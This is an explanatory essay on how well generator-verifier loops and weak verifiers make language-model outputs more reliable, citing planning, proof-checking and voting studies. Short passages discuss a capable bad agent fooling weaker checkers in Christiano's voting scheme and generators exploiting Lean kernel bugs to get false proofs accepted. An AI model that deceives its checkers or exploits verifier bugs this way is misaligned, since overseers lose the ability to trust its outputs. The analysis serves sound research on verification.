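Ordinary random testing has no such bound. In *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule*, Aguilar Martín (2026) used random trial runs to check programs that simulate a moving cart. If a wall stops the cart in a fraction r of runs, a simulator that leaves out the wall passes N runs with probability (1 − r)^N. This formula resembles the one for repeated Freivalds tests, but r can be tiny. At the rarest wall position r was 0.24%, so the faulty simulator would pass 100 random runs 79% of the time. A planning program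 that relied on this simulator drove the cart into the wall in every episode.

### Language models as guessers

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues applied the same division of labour to language models in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024). They argued that the models could not reliably plan or check plans, but were good at suggesting candidates. In their LLM-Modulo proposal, a model suggests a plan, a set of critics examines it, and a controller combines the objections into the next prompt. Hard critics check whether the plan would work, for example whether each action is possible at that point in the plan. Soft critics judge matters such as style, and can be language models. The loop returns a plan only when all the hard critics accept it.

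Soundness then comes entirely from the hard critics. Completeness, the ability to find a solution whenever one exists, depends on whether the generator ever produces one.

The proposal also limits what people do. An expert checks the critics' rules once for each type of problem, and the user fills in missing requirements once for each problem. People don't prompt the model repeatedly, because that would take too much time and risk what Kambhampati and colleagues call a Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner. A person who keeps asking until the answer looks right may be supplying the knowledge that the model lacks.

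Kambhampati and colleagues concede that conventional planning programs can be orders of magnitude more efficient on the problems those programs can handle. They argue that a language model is still useful because it can propose plausible plans for many more kinds of problem, including ones that nobody has written in a planner's formal language.

### Four puzzles with GPT-4

The same group ran the main experiment behind the proposal. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4 on 100 problems of each of four kinds. In Game of 24, the player combines four numbers using arithmetic to make 24. Graph colouring requires giving each point in a network one of a few colours so that no two connected points match. Blocksworld is a planning puzzle about stacking blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld is the same puzzle with the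 actions and objects renamed so that common sense doesn't help.

Each puzzle has a simple exact checker. Software evaluates the arithmetic, looks at both ends of every connection in the network, or follows the plan action by action. The researchers let the loop run for up to 15 rounds and varied what the generator received after a rejection: a bare statement that the answer was wrong, the first error, or every error. In another condition, they gave it no feedback and repeated the original prompt. They also had GPT-4 check its own answers. The figures are percentages of problems solved.

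| | Game of 24 | Graph colouring | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, no checker | 5 | 16 | 40 | 4 |
| GPT-4 as its own checker | 3 | 2 | 55 | 0 |
| Sound checker, bare rejection | 36 | 38 | 60 | 10 |
| Sound checker, first error named | 38 | 37 | 87 | 8 |
| Sound checker, 15 blind draws | 28 | 40 | 68 | 9 |
| Sound checker, 25 blind draws | 42 | 44 | 72 | 14 |

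GPT-4 was released in 2023, so these scores are out of date. Comparing the rows is still useful because it separates the value of the checker from the value of its feedback.

A sound checker raised the score on every puzzle, even when the generator received no feedback. Extra attempts did not help without a way to recognise the correct answers among them. When the researchers drew 15 answers and took the most common one, the scores were 6, 14, 42 and 4, about the same as for a single answer. As a checker for graph colouring, GPT-4 accepted only 6.5% of wrong colourings but also rejected 95.8% of correct ones, so the loop discarded nearly every correct colouring it found.

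Detailed feedback can matter a great deal, although Stechly and colleagues conclude that its content made little difference. In Blocksworld, naming the first error instead of only rejecting the answer raised the score from 60% to 87%, far too large a gap to be chance, and listing every error gave 83%. Fifteen blind draws got only 68%. In three other puzzles, naming the first error changed the score by at most two points, which could easily be chance with 100 problems per puzzle. Detailed feedback presumably helps when the generator understands the problem well enough to use it. GPT-4 had some grasp of stacking blocks, and much less of the same puzzle in scrambled words.

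The same amount of computation allows more blind draws than rounds of feedback, a practical advantage that the table doesn't show. Each round of feedback makes the prompt longer, whereas a blind draw reuses the original prompt.

### When no draw is ever right

The scores also show a problem with the waiting-time argument. GPT-4 solved 40% of Blocksworld problems in one attempt. If every problem had a 40% chance of success on each independent draw, 15 draws would solve 99.95% of them. In practice, 15 draws solved 68%, and ten more added only four points. The 40% was an average over problems that the model solved easily and problems that it almost never solved. For the second group, the expected number of draws, 1/p, may be in the thousands or more, and improving the checker will not reduce it.

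The main objection to this view is that a weak generator may take too long to produce an output the checker accepts, and the mathematics doesn't remove this objection. Given enough time, a generator that prints every possible string, shortest first, would produce a proof that Lean accepts for any theorem Lean can prove. But an alphabet of 100 symbols gives 10¹⁰⁰ strings of just 50 characters, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The generator does determine only the amount of computation here, but that amount is too large for the method to be useful.

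Real models can also have a p that is effectively zero. In a harder version of the simulation task, a patch in a two-dimensional field froze any object that entered it. Aguilar Martín gave language models recordings that included contact with the patch, and none of 156 attempts recovered its rule. The recordings don't explain every failure, because in a variant with more varied contacts, a three-line curve-fitting routine found the patch every time and the language model never did. In that variant, changing the generator helped more than any number of further draws from the model would have.

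A checker can reduce the number of draws a weak generator needs if it can check parts of an answer. Suppose a proof has ten steps and the generator gets each one right 10% of the time. It produces a complete proof with probability 10⁻¹⁰, so the loop needs ten billion draws on average. If the checker can confirm each step separately, the loop needs an average of ten draws per step, or 100 in total. Proof checkers allow this because a long proof can be written as a chain of lemmas, each with its own statement and proof.

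Someone still has to choose the lemmas. The checker can confirm that a lemma is true, but not that it will help prove the theorem. When an Anthropic model wrote a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 2026, it followed an exposition that mathematicians had published in 1995, according to Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean. Given well-chosen lemmas, a generator that could never find the whole proof in one draft may be able to prove each of them.

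### Proof search and program search

Goedel-Prover-V2, a model that Lin, Tang and colleagues released in 2025, writes proofs in Lean and revises them using the compiler's error messages. The researchers tested it on miniF2F, a collection of mathematics problems, mostly from competitions, that people had already formalized. With 32 attempts per problem and no revision, the larger version solved 88.1%. Letting it revise failed proofs using the error messages raised this to 90.4%. Lean alone determined whether a proof was correct, so revision could increase the number of solved problems but could not let a false proof through.

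AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, is an evolutionary search for programs. People choose the problem and write an evaluator that runs and scores candidate programs. Language models then propose changes, the evaluator scores each new version, and the system puts good versions into later prompts for the models to change further. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications of individual numbers. The best earlier method, based on Volker Strassen's 1969 work, used 49.

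Algebra can confirm exactly that the 48-multiplication procedure gives the right product, so the check is sound for that claim, but it can't confirm that 47 multiplications are too few. Kambhampati and colleagues cite FunSearch, an earlier program search, as an example of their own approach, and note that its creators considered the external evaluator critical for screening out flawed candidates.

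### The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The most famous case so far is from November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about the zeta function, which governs how the primes are distributed. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper for people to read. In *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Torres (2026) relays a description of the work as months of repeated, expert-guided effort, so the generator was a person and a model together.

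A day later, Lean's users declared full confidence in the result. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four grounds for this:

1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is correct. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had examined it.
2. The code compiles, as dozens of people had found on their own machines.
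3. The theorem at the end of the code is exactly Mathlib's statement. Two independent programs compared them.
4. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accept the proof.

Most of this work concerned what Lean had checked, while checking the logic took little time. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one independent checker, nanoda, verified the whole exported proof in under 28 minutes.

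Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran a separate set of checks with Claude Code. He reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files compiled and that Lean's own checker accepted every one. Another checker, Nanoda, found no errors in the 1,484,729 definitions and lemmas that the main theorems depend on. A Lean file can "prove" anything if it first assumes it as an axiom, so Rubinstein also looked for hidden assumptions and found only Lean's three standard axioms. On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, also using Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, which passed six checkers the next day.

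So people guided the search, wrote the statement, confirmed that the code proved that statement, and ran the checkers. None of them had to understand the proof, and the work of understanding it has barely begun. Rubinstein's 265-page working guide still reduces the hypothesis to thirteen assumptions that it leaves unproved, though the Lean code proves them.

### Bugs in the checker and the wording of the theorem

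The communities used several checkers because Lean's had recently failed. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known open problem, and Lean accepted it. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, de Moura (2026) explains that Lean's kernel, which does the final checking, was missing a check. The false proof also passed a week-old copy of nanoda, which had a different bug. Lean's developers fixed the kernel within hours of a clear report, and the current version of nanoda no longer had its bug. De Moura stresses that the fault was in the program, not in Lean's logic. That distinction does little to protect a refinement loop, because a generator that makes enough attempts can find any false proof that the program will accept.

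Lean's developers responded with con-leche, a checker that Joachim Breitner and Claude wrote along with a proof that it can't accept a false theorem if set theory is consistent. de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, points out that the compiler for con-leche could still have bugs, so the team also wrote a version in Rust. Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche, which leaves a small circularity. Even so, a false proof would now have to get past several programs with different weaknesses. Both new checkers accepted the Riemann proof. Breitner (2026) reports in *Riemann con leche* that he had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to.

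None of this helps if the code states the wrong theorem, because a checker is sound only against its specification. Loeffler and Stoll's *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) described the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis more than a year before anyone had a proof. Other results have been treated less carefully. Xena's post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that in about 38 of 290 OpenAI papers with accompanying Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem.

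## The case that a checker better than chance is enough

Sound checkers exist for only a small part of what people ask language models to do. For a diagnosis, a legal argument or a proof in ordinary prose, the checker is usually a person or another model, and both make mistakes. The most permissive of the three views is that such a checker can still make answers more reliable, even if it is no stronger than the generator. Its supporters argue that judging an answer is often easier than producing one, and that many unreliable verdicts can be combined into a reliable one.

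### Recognising an answer and recalling it

The generation-verification gap is how much better a system is at judging answers than at producing them. People, for example, often recognise a name they could not recall. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, measured this gap for facts. A verifier that approves everything scores well when most candidate answers are right, so they subtracted the score a verifier would get by always giving the same verdict. If 10% of the candidates are wrong, a verifier gets credit only for accuracy above 90%.

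Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about the score of a 2013 basketball game, and Alice is right. When researchers asked OpenAI's GPT 5.4 for scores from that period, it was right about half the time. When they gave it a score to check, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the incorrect ones. If its verdicts on the two scores are independent, it accepts only Alice's score in 70% of such disputes (0.80 × 0.88) and only Bob's in 2.4% (0.20 × 0.12). In the rest, it accepts both or neither. The model does better at settling the dispute than at producing the score partly because Alice and Bob have already narrowed many possible scores to two.

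Davidson and colleagues studied how the gap arises by training open models on sentences stating invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease. The models learned to recognise the facts before they could recall them, and later training on unrelated facts damaged recall more than recognition.

The researchers then rewrote every training sentence to give a different answer. The models switched to producing the new answer, but as verifiers they accepted both the old answer and the new one. Here the generator was right and the verifier wrong, probably because no sentence stated that the old answer was false, as is also usually the case in real-world news.

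### Learning to verify without learning to generate

One might think that a model has to be able to solve a problem before it can reliably judge solutions. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, proved that this is false even for a type of verifier that seems to combine the two abilities. An implicit reward model scores an answer by how much training has raised the model's probability of producing it:

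score(y) = β ln(p(y) / p₀(y)).

Here p₀(y) is the probability of answer y before training, p(y) is its probability after training, and β is a positive constant. Raising an answer's score means making the model more likely to produce it. So it seems that a model that scores every correct answer above every wrong one should be good at producing correct answers.

A model can rank answers perfectly and still rarely produce a correct one. Suppose we multiply the original model's probability of every correct answer by 20, then rescale all the probabilities to add up to 1. Rescaling shifts every score by the same amount, so each correct answer now scores exactly β ln 20 higher than each wrong one. But the new model's chance of producing a correct answer is at most 20 times the original's. If that chance was one in a trillion, it is now about one in 50 billion.

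The general theorem replaces 20 with exp(δ/β), where δ is the required difference in score between correct and wrong answers. A perfect verifier with that margin can exist even if training raises the chance of generating a correct answer by no more than this factor, which doesn't depend on the problem. If the original model's chance of success falls too fast with problem length for repeated sampling to be practical, the same can be true when the verifier generates answers.

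The theorem shows that such a verifier can exist, but not that training will find it, so the researchers also ran an experiment. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. It is easy to check whether a route is a Hamiltonian cycle, but nobody knows a fast way to find one in every network. The researchers trained Pythia-1B, a small language model, on pairs of routes in which only one was a Hamiltonian cycle. On new networks, the model scored the correct route higher in 99.3% of pairs. When asked to produce routes itself, it never produced a correct one, even for the networks in its training data.

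This is good evidence that a model can verify answers without being able to generate them, but the training data included correct routes, which had to come from another source. The task was also to choose between two routes, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The paper's main finding is that verifiers of this type rely heavily on the particular words in an answer. They often did worse on paraphrased or translated answers than reward models that compute the score with a separate output layer.

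### Three agents and a vote

The simplest way to combine verdicts is a majority vote. Suppose each checker accepts 60% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, and the checkers err independently. A majority vote of 11 checkers accepts about 75% of correct answers and 25% of wrong ones. With 101 checkers, the figures are about 98% and 2%.

Majority voting fails when the checkers are too lenient. If each accepts 90% of correct answers and 70% of wrong ones, a majority vote among many checkers will approve nearly everything. If approval instead requires more than 80 acceptances out of 100, correct answers pass over 99% of the time and wrong ones about 1%. Independent checkers that are better than chance (1 − b > a) are therefore enough, but only with a cutoff between the two acceptance rates. Setting that cutoff requires knowing roughly what the rates are.

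In 2016 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed reliability amplification, a way for AI agents to check each other. He wanted to build a capable system out of many calls to weaker agents, but errors accumulate across those calls. If a task depends on ten decisions and each has a 1% chance of being bad, the task fails almost 10% of the time.

In his model, a randomly drawn agent is bad with small probability ε and otherwise good. The procedure draws three agents, which discuss the problem and each propose an action. Each agent then approves the proposals it finds acceptable, and the procedure picks at random among the proposals with the most approvals.

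If ε = 1%, two or three of the agents are bad with probability of about 3ε², or 0.03%, and the vote offers no protection in that case. Exactly one is bad with probability of about 3ε, or 3%. Choosing a proposal at random would then select the bad one a third of the time, for a failure rate of about 1%, no better than using a single agent. But if the two good agents always recognise each other's proposals as good, the bad proposal gets at most one approval and loses. The total failure rate then falls from ε to the order of ε².

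That is the best case. If the bad proposal wins a quarter of the time instead of a third, the failure rate falls only from 1% to about 0.8%. Christiano hoped that any real ability to recognise good proposals would give some improvement, and that repeating the procedure could then give a large one.

He also described cases in which it fails. Suppose there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and an agent picks among them at random. If agents with different good answers can't recognise each other's answers as good, voting doesn't help, and the failure rate stays at 1%. Ordinary redundant computing avoids this problem because all the working copies return the same answer.

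A bad agent that is much more capable than the other two may be able to make a harmful proposal look best to both of them. The procedure could then fail whenever any of the three agents is bad, which happens about 3% of the time, three times the rate for a single agent.

The calculation also assumes that failure is unlikely on every input. If a question misleads 60% of agents, at least two of three will be wrong 65% of the time, so voting makes the result worse. Christiano treated this as a separate problem, which he called security amplification.

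### Weighting weak verifiers by how often they agree

A vote counts every verifier equally, although some are much better than others. If a verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, its approval triples the odds that an answer is correct. If it accepts 55% of correct answers and 45% of wrong ones, its approval raises the odds by only about a fifth.

Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, built a system called Weaver that weights verdicts in this way. It converts each verifier's scores into accept or reject, discards verifiers that carry little information, and estimates the accuracy of the rest, mostly from how often pairs of them agree. Two verifiers that track correctness will agree more often than their overall acceptance rates would predict, but a verifier that responds to noise won't show this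 extra agreement with the others. Weaver gets the overall share of correct answers from a small labelled set.

The researchers generated 100 answers per question with Llama 3.3 70B, released in 2024, and used 33 models of similar or smaller size as verifiers. They tested the system on four sets of mathematics, science and general knowledge questions. GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, was the hardest. The figures are percentages of questions answered correctly.

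| Method | Average of four sets | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | 68.4 | 42.9 |
| Most common of 100 answers | 72.2 | 47.4 |
| Highest average score from ten verifiers | 69.1 | 41.3 |
| Weaver | 87.7 | 72.1 |
| Perfect choice among the 100 answers | 91.9 | 81.0 |

Saad-Falcon and colleagues, unlike Davidson and colleagues, define the generation-verification gap as coverage (the last row) minus the share of questions for which the verifier picks a correct answer. By that definition, Weaver left an average gap of 4.2 points, compared with 22.8 for the plain average of ten verifiers. But three of the four sets are multiple-choice, so 100 draws will sometimes include the right option by luck, and coverage makes the generator look better than it is.

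The verifiers did not have to be larger than the generator. With an 8-billion-parameter generator and verifiers no larger than that, Weaver averaged 70.0%, compared with 57.2% for choosing the most common answer. The researchers also trained a 400-million-parameter model to imitate Weaver's combined verdicts. It kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, although the held-out fifth used for testing came from the same dataset as the training data.

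Weaver's calculations assume that the verifiers' errors are independent, given whether an answer is correct, and that most verifiers are better than chance. Without the second assumption, agreement among verifiers may not show whether they are usually right or usually wrong in the same way. Adding verifiers helped less and less, which the researchers attribute partly to biases the verifiers share on hard examples. Weaver also had trouble with AIMO 2024, a set of competition problems for which few of the generated answers were correct.

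A single small verifier can also judge a larger generator after training. Garg, Tekin and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Reasoning*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to score answers in pairs and explain its scores. Before training, it gave nearly every answer a high score. After training, it judged answers from a 32-billion-parameter model on AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition. The larger model generated more answers only if the verifier rated both answers in the first pair as wrong. This method reached 77% accuracy with three-quarters of the text that majority voting needed.

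Its explanations were less useful than its scores. When Garg and colleagues gave them to three generators as feedback, accuracy on two years of the competition changed by −1 to +6 percentage points. Each year has 30 problems, so one problem is worth about three points.

### Checking one step at a time

Weaver evaluates whole answers, whereas *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) proves a guarantee for a verifier that checks each step of an argument as the generator writes it. In the earlier example of a ten-step proof, checking each step cut the expected number of draws from ten billion to 100. That checker was sound, so that result doesn't show what happens when the checker is a model that learned from examples and sometimes makes mistakes.

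A generator is α-good for a problem if, after any correct partial solution it has produced, its next step is correct with probability at least α. If a solution takes L steps, the generator's chance of writing a correct one in a single attempt may be as low as α^L. A group of generators is also α-good if at least one of them meets this standard at each step. For example, one could be good at calculus and another at geometry.

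The verifier sees the problem and the solution so far (the prefix) and judges only the last step, on the assumption that the earlier ones are correct. The combined system works as follows:

1. Ask each generator for a next step.
2. If the verifier accepts any of the candidates, add one to the solution and move on.
3. If it rejects them all, ask again, up to a fixed number of times.
4. If the limit is reached, answer "I don't know".

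For one generator, the chance that k tries all produce wrong steps is at most (1 − α)^k, which is less than e^(−αk). Setting the limit on tries to k = (1/α) ln(L/δ) makes this chance at most δ/L for each step, and therefore at most δ across all L steps. With α = 0.1, L = 10 and δ = 1%, the limit is 70 tries per step.

To train the verifier, the researchers' algorithm runs this loop on sample problems while an expert labels the steps. The verifier is updated when it makes a mistake, and the algorithm tests the resulting versions on fresh problems and selects one. Let q be the share of problems for which the generators are α-good, s the chance that the verifier accepts a wrong step while working on a new problem, and r the chance that it rejects a correct one. With high probability over the training, the final system has these properties:

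- It returns a wrong solution with probability at most s.
- It answers "I don't know" with probability at most (1 − q) + r + s + δ.

With q = 90%, s = 1%, r = 4% and δ = 1%, the system returns a wrong solution on at most 1% of problems and gives up on at most 16%. Only false acceptances lead to wrong solutions, while false rejections mainly increase the number of "I don't know" answers.

This is a strong result about weak generators, but it doesn't show that a weak checker is enough. Suppose the step checker accepts 60% of correct steps and 40% of wrong ones, and the generator is right 10% of the time. Only one accepted step in seven is correct, and the chance that all ten steps of a ten-step solution are correct is about four in a billion. For the whole solution to be correct 90% of the time, about 99% of accepted steps must be correct. Even if the checker never rejects a correct step, it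 can accept only about one wrong step in 900. The theorem therefore supports the second view, that the checker should be close to sound, more than the third.

Balcan and colleagues also need several assumptions to show that training can produce such a verifier. The set of verifiers that training can choose from must include a perfect one, the expert's labels must be correct, and it must be possible to judge each step from the problem and the steps before it. The expert must also reject steps that are valid but lead nowhere, or the system could accept a series of true statements that never reaches a solution. Balcan and colleagues leave noisy labels as an open question, and their algorithms may take too long to run in practice.

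Requiring that a verifier never accept a wrong step during training can greatly increase the number of mistakes it makes. If one of a million possible verifiers is the right one, a learner that may wrongly accept or wrongly reject steps can find it after about 20 mistakes, while a learner that may never accept a wrong step can make as many as 999,999, all of them false rejections.

The verifier also has to be trained interactively, on the results of its own errors. After a false rejection, the generator may produce kinds of wrong steps that it would otherwise never produce. Sessions with a perfect checker don't include these steps, so a verifier trained only on such sessions isn't trained to handle them. The researchers construct a case in which this training either makes the verifier reject correct steps at a constant rate, however much data it has, or gives it a much higher rate of false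 acceptances than interactive training would.

### Proofs from mathematical olympiads

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu et al., 2025) directly tested whether checking is easier than solving for models. The researchers gave 80 recent olympiad problems to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and kept 200 of the solutions. Mathematicians spent over 500 hours labelling the 1,860 steps in these solutions, counting a step as wrong if it contained an error or depended on an earlier one. They judged 1,080 steps (58%) correct.

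Each of the three models then checked its own solutions. For each problem, the researchers compared the share of steps the model got right with the share it judged correctly. The second share was nearly always higher, and the researchers suggest that verifiers may not need to be as powerful as the best generators.

This comparison sets a low bar, because a checker that accepts every step gets the same score as the solver. If 58% of steps are correct, approving all of them is right 58% of the time. A checker that rejects more incorrect steps than correct ones will score higher than the solver.

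A verifier can be better than chance and still be of little use, as the results for Llama 3.3 70B show. The paper's summary scores imply that it accepted about 98% of correct steps and 90% of wrong ones, so it was better than chance. About 61% of its verdicts were right, compared with the 58% of steps that were correct. But only about 60% of the steps it accepted were correct, so using it as a filter would have made almost no difference. GPT-5 was a much better verifier, with an average accuracy of 87% when correct and wrong steps counted equally.

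Pandit and colleagues found that weak verifiers failed mainly by approving nearly everything. Even a relatively strong open-source verifier, Seed-OSS-36B, accepted an argument that claimed a general identity after establishing it at only one point. Models that were better at solving hard problems also tended to be better verifiers, and the researchers suggest that checking may require some solving ability. Razin and colleagues proved that a verifier without that ability can exist, but models not trained specifically to check olympiad proofs may still have to work through the mathematics to find a mistake.

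Combining verdicts did not help much here either. When a smaller model, gpt-oss-20B, judged each step several times with little reasoning, a majority vote of up to 16 runs was not meaningfully better than a single run. Letting the model reason for longer raised its score from 60 to 71 on a scale that penalises uneven accuracy on correct and wrong steps. Repeated runs of one model are far from independent, so this is a harder test for voting than combining Weaver's 33 different verifiers.

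### Research mathematics with a model as the judge

Systems for research mathematics now use model verifiers in refinement loops. In *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026), an agent called Rethlas writes a proof in ordinary mathematical prose and a verification agent checks it. If the verifier finds a fault, the generator uses its comments to revise the proof. Once a proof passes, a second system, Archon, translates it into Lean and fills in any gaps. The fallible verifier thus filters which proofs are formalised, and Lean's sound checker does the final check.

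*QED* (2026) describes an open-source system that can work without the formal stage. Its developers found that a prover and verifier with a shared context produced circular reasoning, so they split the two into separate agents. They also require the prover to mark the key original step of each proof, because models tended to skip the hardest part and elaborate on the easy parts.

The system was tested on 18 research projects. With GPT-5.5 as both prover and verifier, the verifier accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and none of the 17 was wrong. This is impressive for a verifier no stronger than the generator, although with only 17 cases, the true error rate among accepted proofs could still be as high as 16%. The verifier was also very strict. If all 197 rejected proofs were wrong, a checker that accepted 40% of wrong proofs would have let about 79 of them through.

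### When checking is easier only on average

The argument from combined verdicts depends on checkers being better than chance on each question, and a checker can be better than chance on average but worse than chance on some questions. Suppose each checker judges answers correctly 70% of the time on four-fifths of the questions and 40% of the time on the rest, where wrong answers look more convincing than right ones. With enough independent votes, the panel's accuracy rises towards 100% on the first group but falls towards zero on the second. Its overall accuracy is still about 80%, compared with 64% for a single checker.

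People may need a checker most for those questions. If the generator already gets most of the first group right, most of its errors are in the second, especially if the generator and the checkers share misconceptions. The models that Davidson and colleagues retrained had this problem with superseded facts. Such models could be excellent at checking facts in general and still all approve the same outdated answer.

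Measuring a and b separately for different kinds of question can reveal such a group if someone has correct labels for it. Labels for the hardest questions take a lot of work to produce; Hard2Verify required 500 hours. Without labels, no one can tell from the checkers' agreement whether they are all right or all wrong.

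## How accurate a verifier must be for one round to help

A round of refinement raises accuracy if it corrects more answers than it spoils. Both numbers depend on the verifier's error rates, the generator's initial accuracy, and what the generator does after a rejection. These quantities give an exact condition for a round to help. The requirement that the verifier be more accurate than the generator and the weaker requirement that it do better than chance are both special cases of this condition.

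### Corrections against corruptions

A generator with accuracy p gives a share 1 − p of wrong answers, of which the round fixes a fraction c (the correction rate), and a share p of right answers, of which it spoils a fraction γ (the corruption rate). So

change in accuracy = (1 − p)c − pγ.

This is only bookkeeping, so it holds for any round of any loop, with or without a verifier. The change is positive when

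c > γ × p/(1 − p).

The multiplier p/(1 − p) is the number of right answers for every wrong one. It is 3 when the generator is 75% accurate and 19 when it is 95% accurate. To break even, a round that spoils 2% of right answers must fix 6% of wrong ones if the generator is 75% accurate, and 38% if it is 95% accurate. With a 95% accurate generator, a round that spoils more than one in 19 right answers loses accuracy even if it fixes every wrong one.

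*Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) measured both rates on 500 arithmetic problems. Llama 3.2, an open language model, first got 419 right on its own. It then solved all 500 again with a worked solution by Mistral, another open model, in its prompt. It fixed 32 of its 81 wrong answers but spoiled 114 of the 419 right ones, so its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. Even fixing all 81 wrong answers would not have made up for the 114 it spoiled.

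Swapping the models had the opposite effect. Mistral alone got 173 of 500 problems right (34.6%). When shown Llama's solutions, it fixed 263 of its 327 wrong answers and got only 10 wrong that it had previously got right, which raised its accuracy to 85.2%. That is close to Llama's own 83.8%, so Mistral may mostly have been adopting Llama's answers.

Reitich also tested how the contents of the prompt affect corruption, using short Python tasks. Llama 3.2 wrote a program for each of 960 tasks, and 357 passed their tests. When Reitich asked Llama to revise those 357, it broke 28. When the prompt also contained material written by Mistral, it broke 100. The experiment covered only working programs, so it measured γ and not c. To break even over the whole set, revision would have had to repair 28 of the 603 failed programs (4.6%) without Mistral's material and 100 (16.6%) with it.

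A much larger comparison shows how much the starting accuracy matters. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions*, asked 29 open models to reconsider their answers without new information. Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), 10 of 28 on GSM8K (school arithmetic problems) and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause (questions about cause and correlation). The table below includes two of Zhang's results with Reitich's. Setting the change in accuracy to zero gives the break-even accuracy, c/(c + γ). A round with rates c and γ helps a generator that starts below this accuracy and harms one that starts above it.

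| Round | Accuracy before | c | γ | Break-even accuracy | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 with Mistral's solutions | 83.8% | 39.5% | 27.2% | 59% | 67.4% |
| Mistral with Llama 3.2's solutions | 34.6% | 80.4% | 5.8% | 93% | 85.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B revising GSM8K answers | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | 65% | 43.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B revising BoolQ answers | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | 87% | 88.2% |

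The two Llama 3.1 models fixed the same share of their errors, and the larger one changed a much smaller share of its right answers to wrong ones. Yet the smaller model gained 25 points of accuracy while the larger one lost accuracy, because most of the larger model's answers were right to begin with.

The smaller model's gain is less impressive than it looks. *A Training-Free Regeneration Paradigm* (Li, Wu and Boulet, 2026) reports 84.8% on GSM8K for the same model in a single attempt, using a prompt that included worked examples with step-by-step reasoning. Zhang's first prompt evidently drew on much less of the model's ability, and a second attempt recovered some of the difference.

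### Adding the verifier

Suppose the loop keeps every answer the verifier accepts and revises the rest. A wrong answer becomes right only if the verifier rejects it and the generator then repairs it. The verifier rejects a share 1 − a of wrong answers, which we can call its catch rate. Let q_w be the chance that the generator repairs a wrong answer after a rejection. A right answer becomes wrong only if the verifier rejects it, with probability b, and the revision then spoils it. Let q_c be the chance that a rejected right answer survives. Then

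c = (1 − a)q_w and γ = b(1 − q_c).

Substituting these into the break-even condition and rearranging gives

(1 − a)/b > p/(1 − p) × (1 − q_c)/q_w.

The left side is the verifier's probability of rejecting a wrong answer divided by its probability of rejecting a right one, and the right side depends only on the generator. *The Calibration Floor* (Chen, Qu and Wang, 2026) gives the same condition in different notation for loops in which a model revises an answer when its own confidence in it is low.

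There is therefore no single accuracy that a verifier must reach. The requirement depends on how the generator responds to a rejection.

With yes-or-no questions, the loop can simply flip every rejected answer. A flipped wrong answer is always right and a flipped right answer is always wrong, so q_w = 1 and q_c = 0. Accuracy after the round is

p + (1 − p)(1 − a) − pb = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)(1 − a),

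which is the verifier's own overall accuracy. The final answer is right exactly when the verdict was right, so the generator's answer no longer matters once the verifier has judged it. Here the verifier has to be more accurate than the generator. With a = 30% and b = 10%, it raises a 70% generator to 84% but lowers a 90% generator to 88%.

If the generator instead discards the rejected answer and draws a new one, the new answer is right with probability p whatever the old one was. So q_w = q_c = p, and the change is

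(1 − p)(1 − a)p − pb(1 − p) = p(1 − p)(1 − a − b).

This is positive whenever 1 − a > b, so any verifier that is better than chance improves accuracy. The answers such a verifier rejects have an accuracy below p, and redrawing them raises it to p. The verifier with a = 30% and b = 10% now raises the 90% generator's accuracy to 95.4%.

But the formula treats every question as equally hard. If the generator gets a particular question right with probability pᵢ, the gain on that question is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)(1 − a − b), which is zero if pᵢ is 0 or 1. A generator that is always right on 80% of questions and always wrong on the other 20% gains nothing from redrawing, even with a perfect verifier. As with voting, the verifier also has to be better than chance on the questions where the generator's answers vary, not just on average.

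Editing usually lies between these cases. Suppose the generator is 80% accurate, repairs 20% of the wrong answers that the verifier rejects, and keeps 90% of the rejected right answers intact. Then the change is

0.2 × 0.2 × (1 − a) − 0.8 × 0.1 × b = 0.04(1 − a) − 0.08b.

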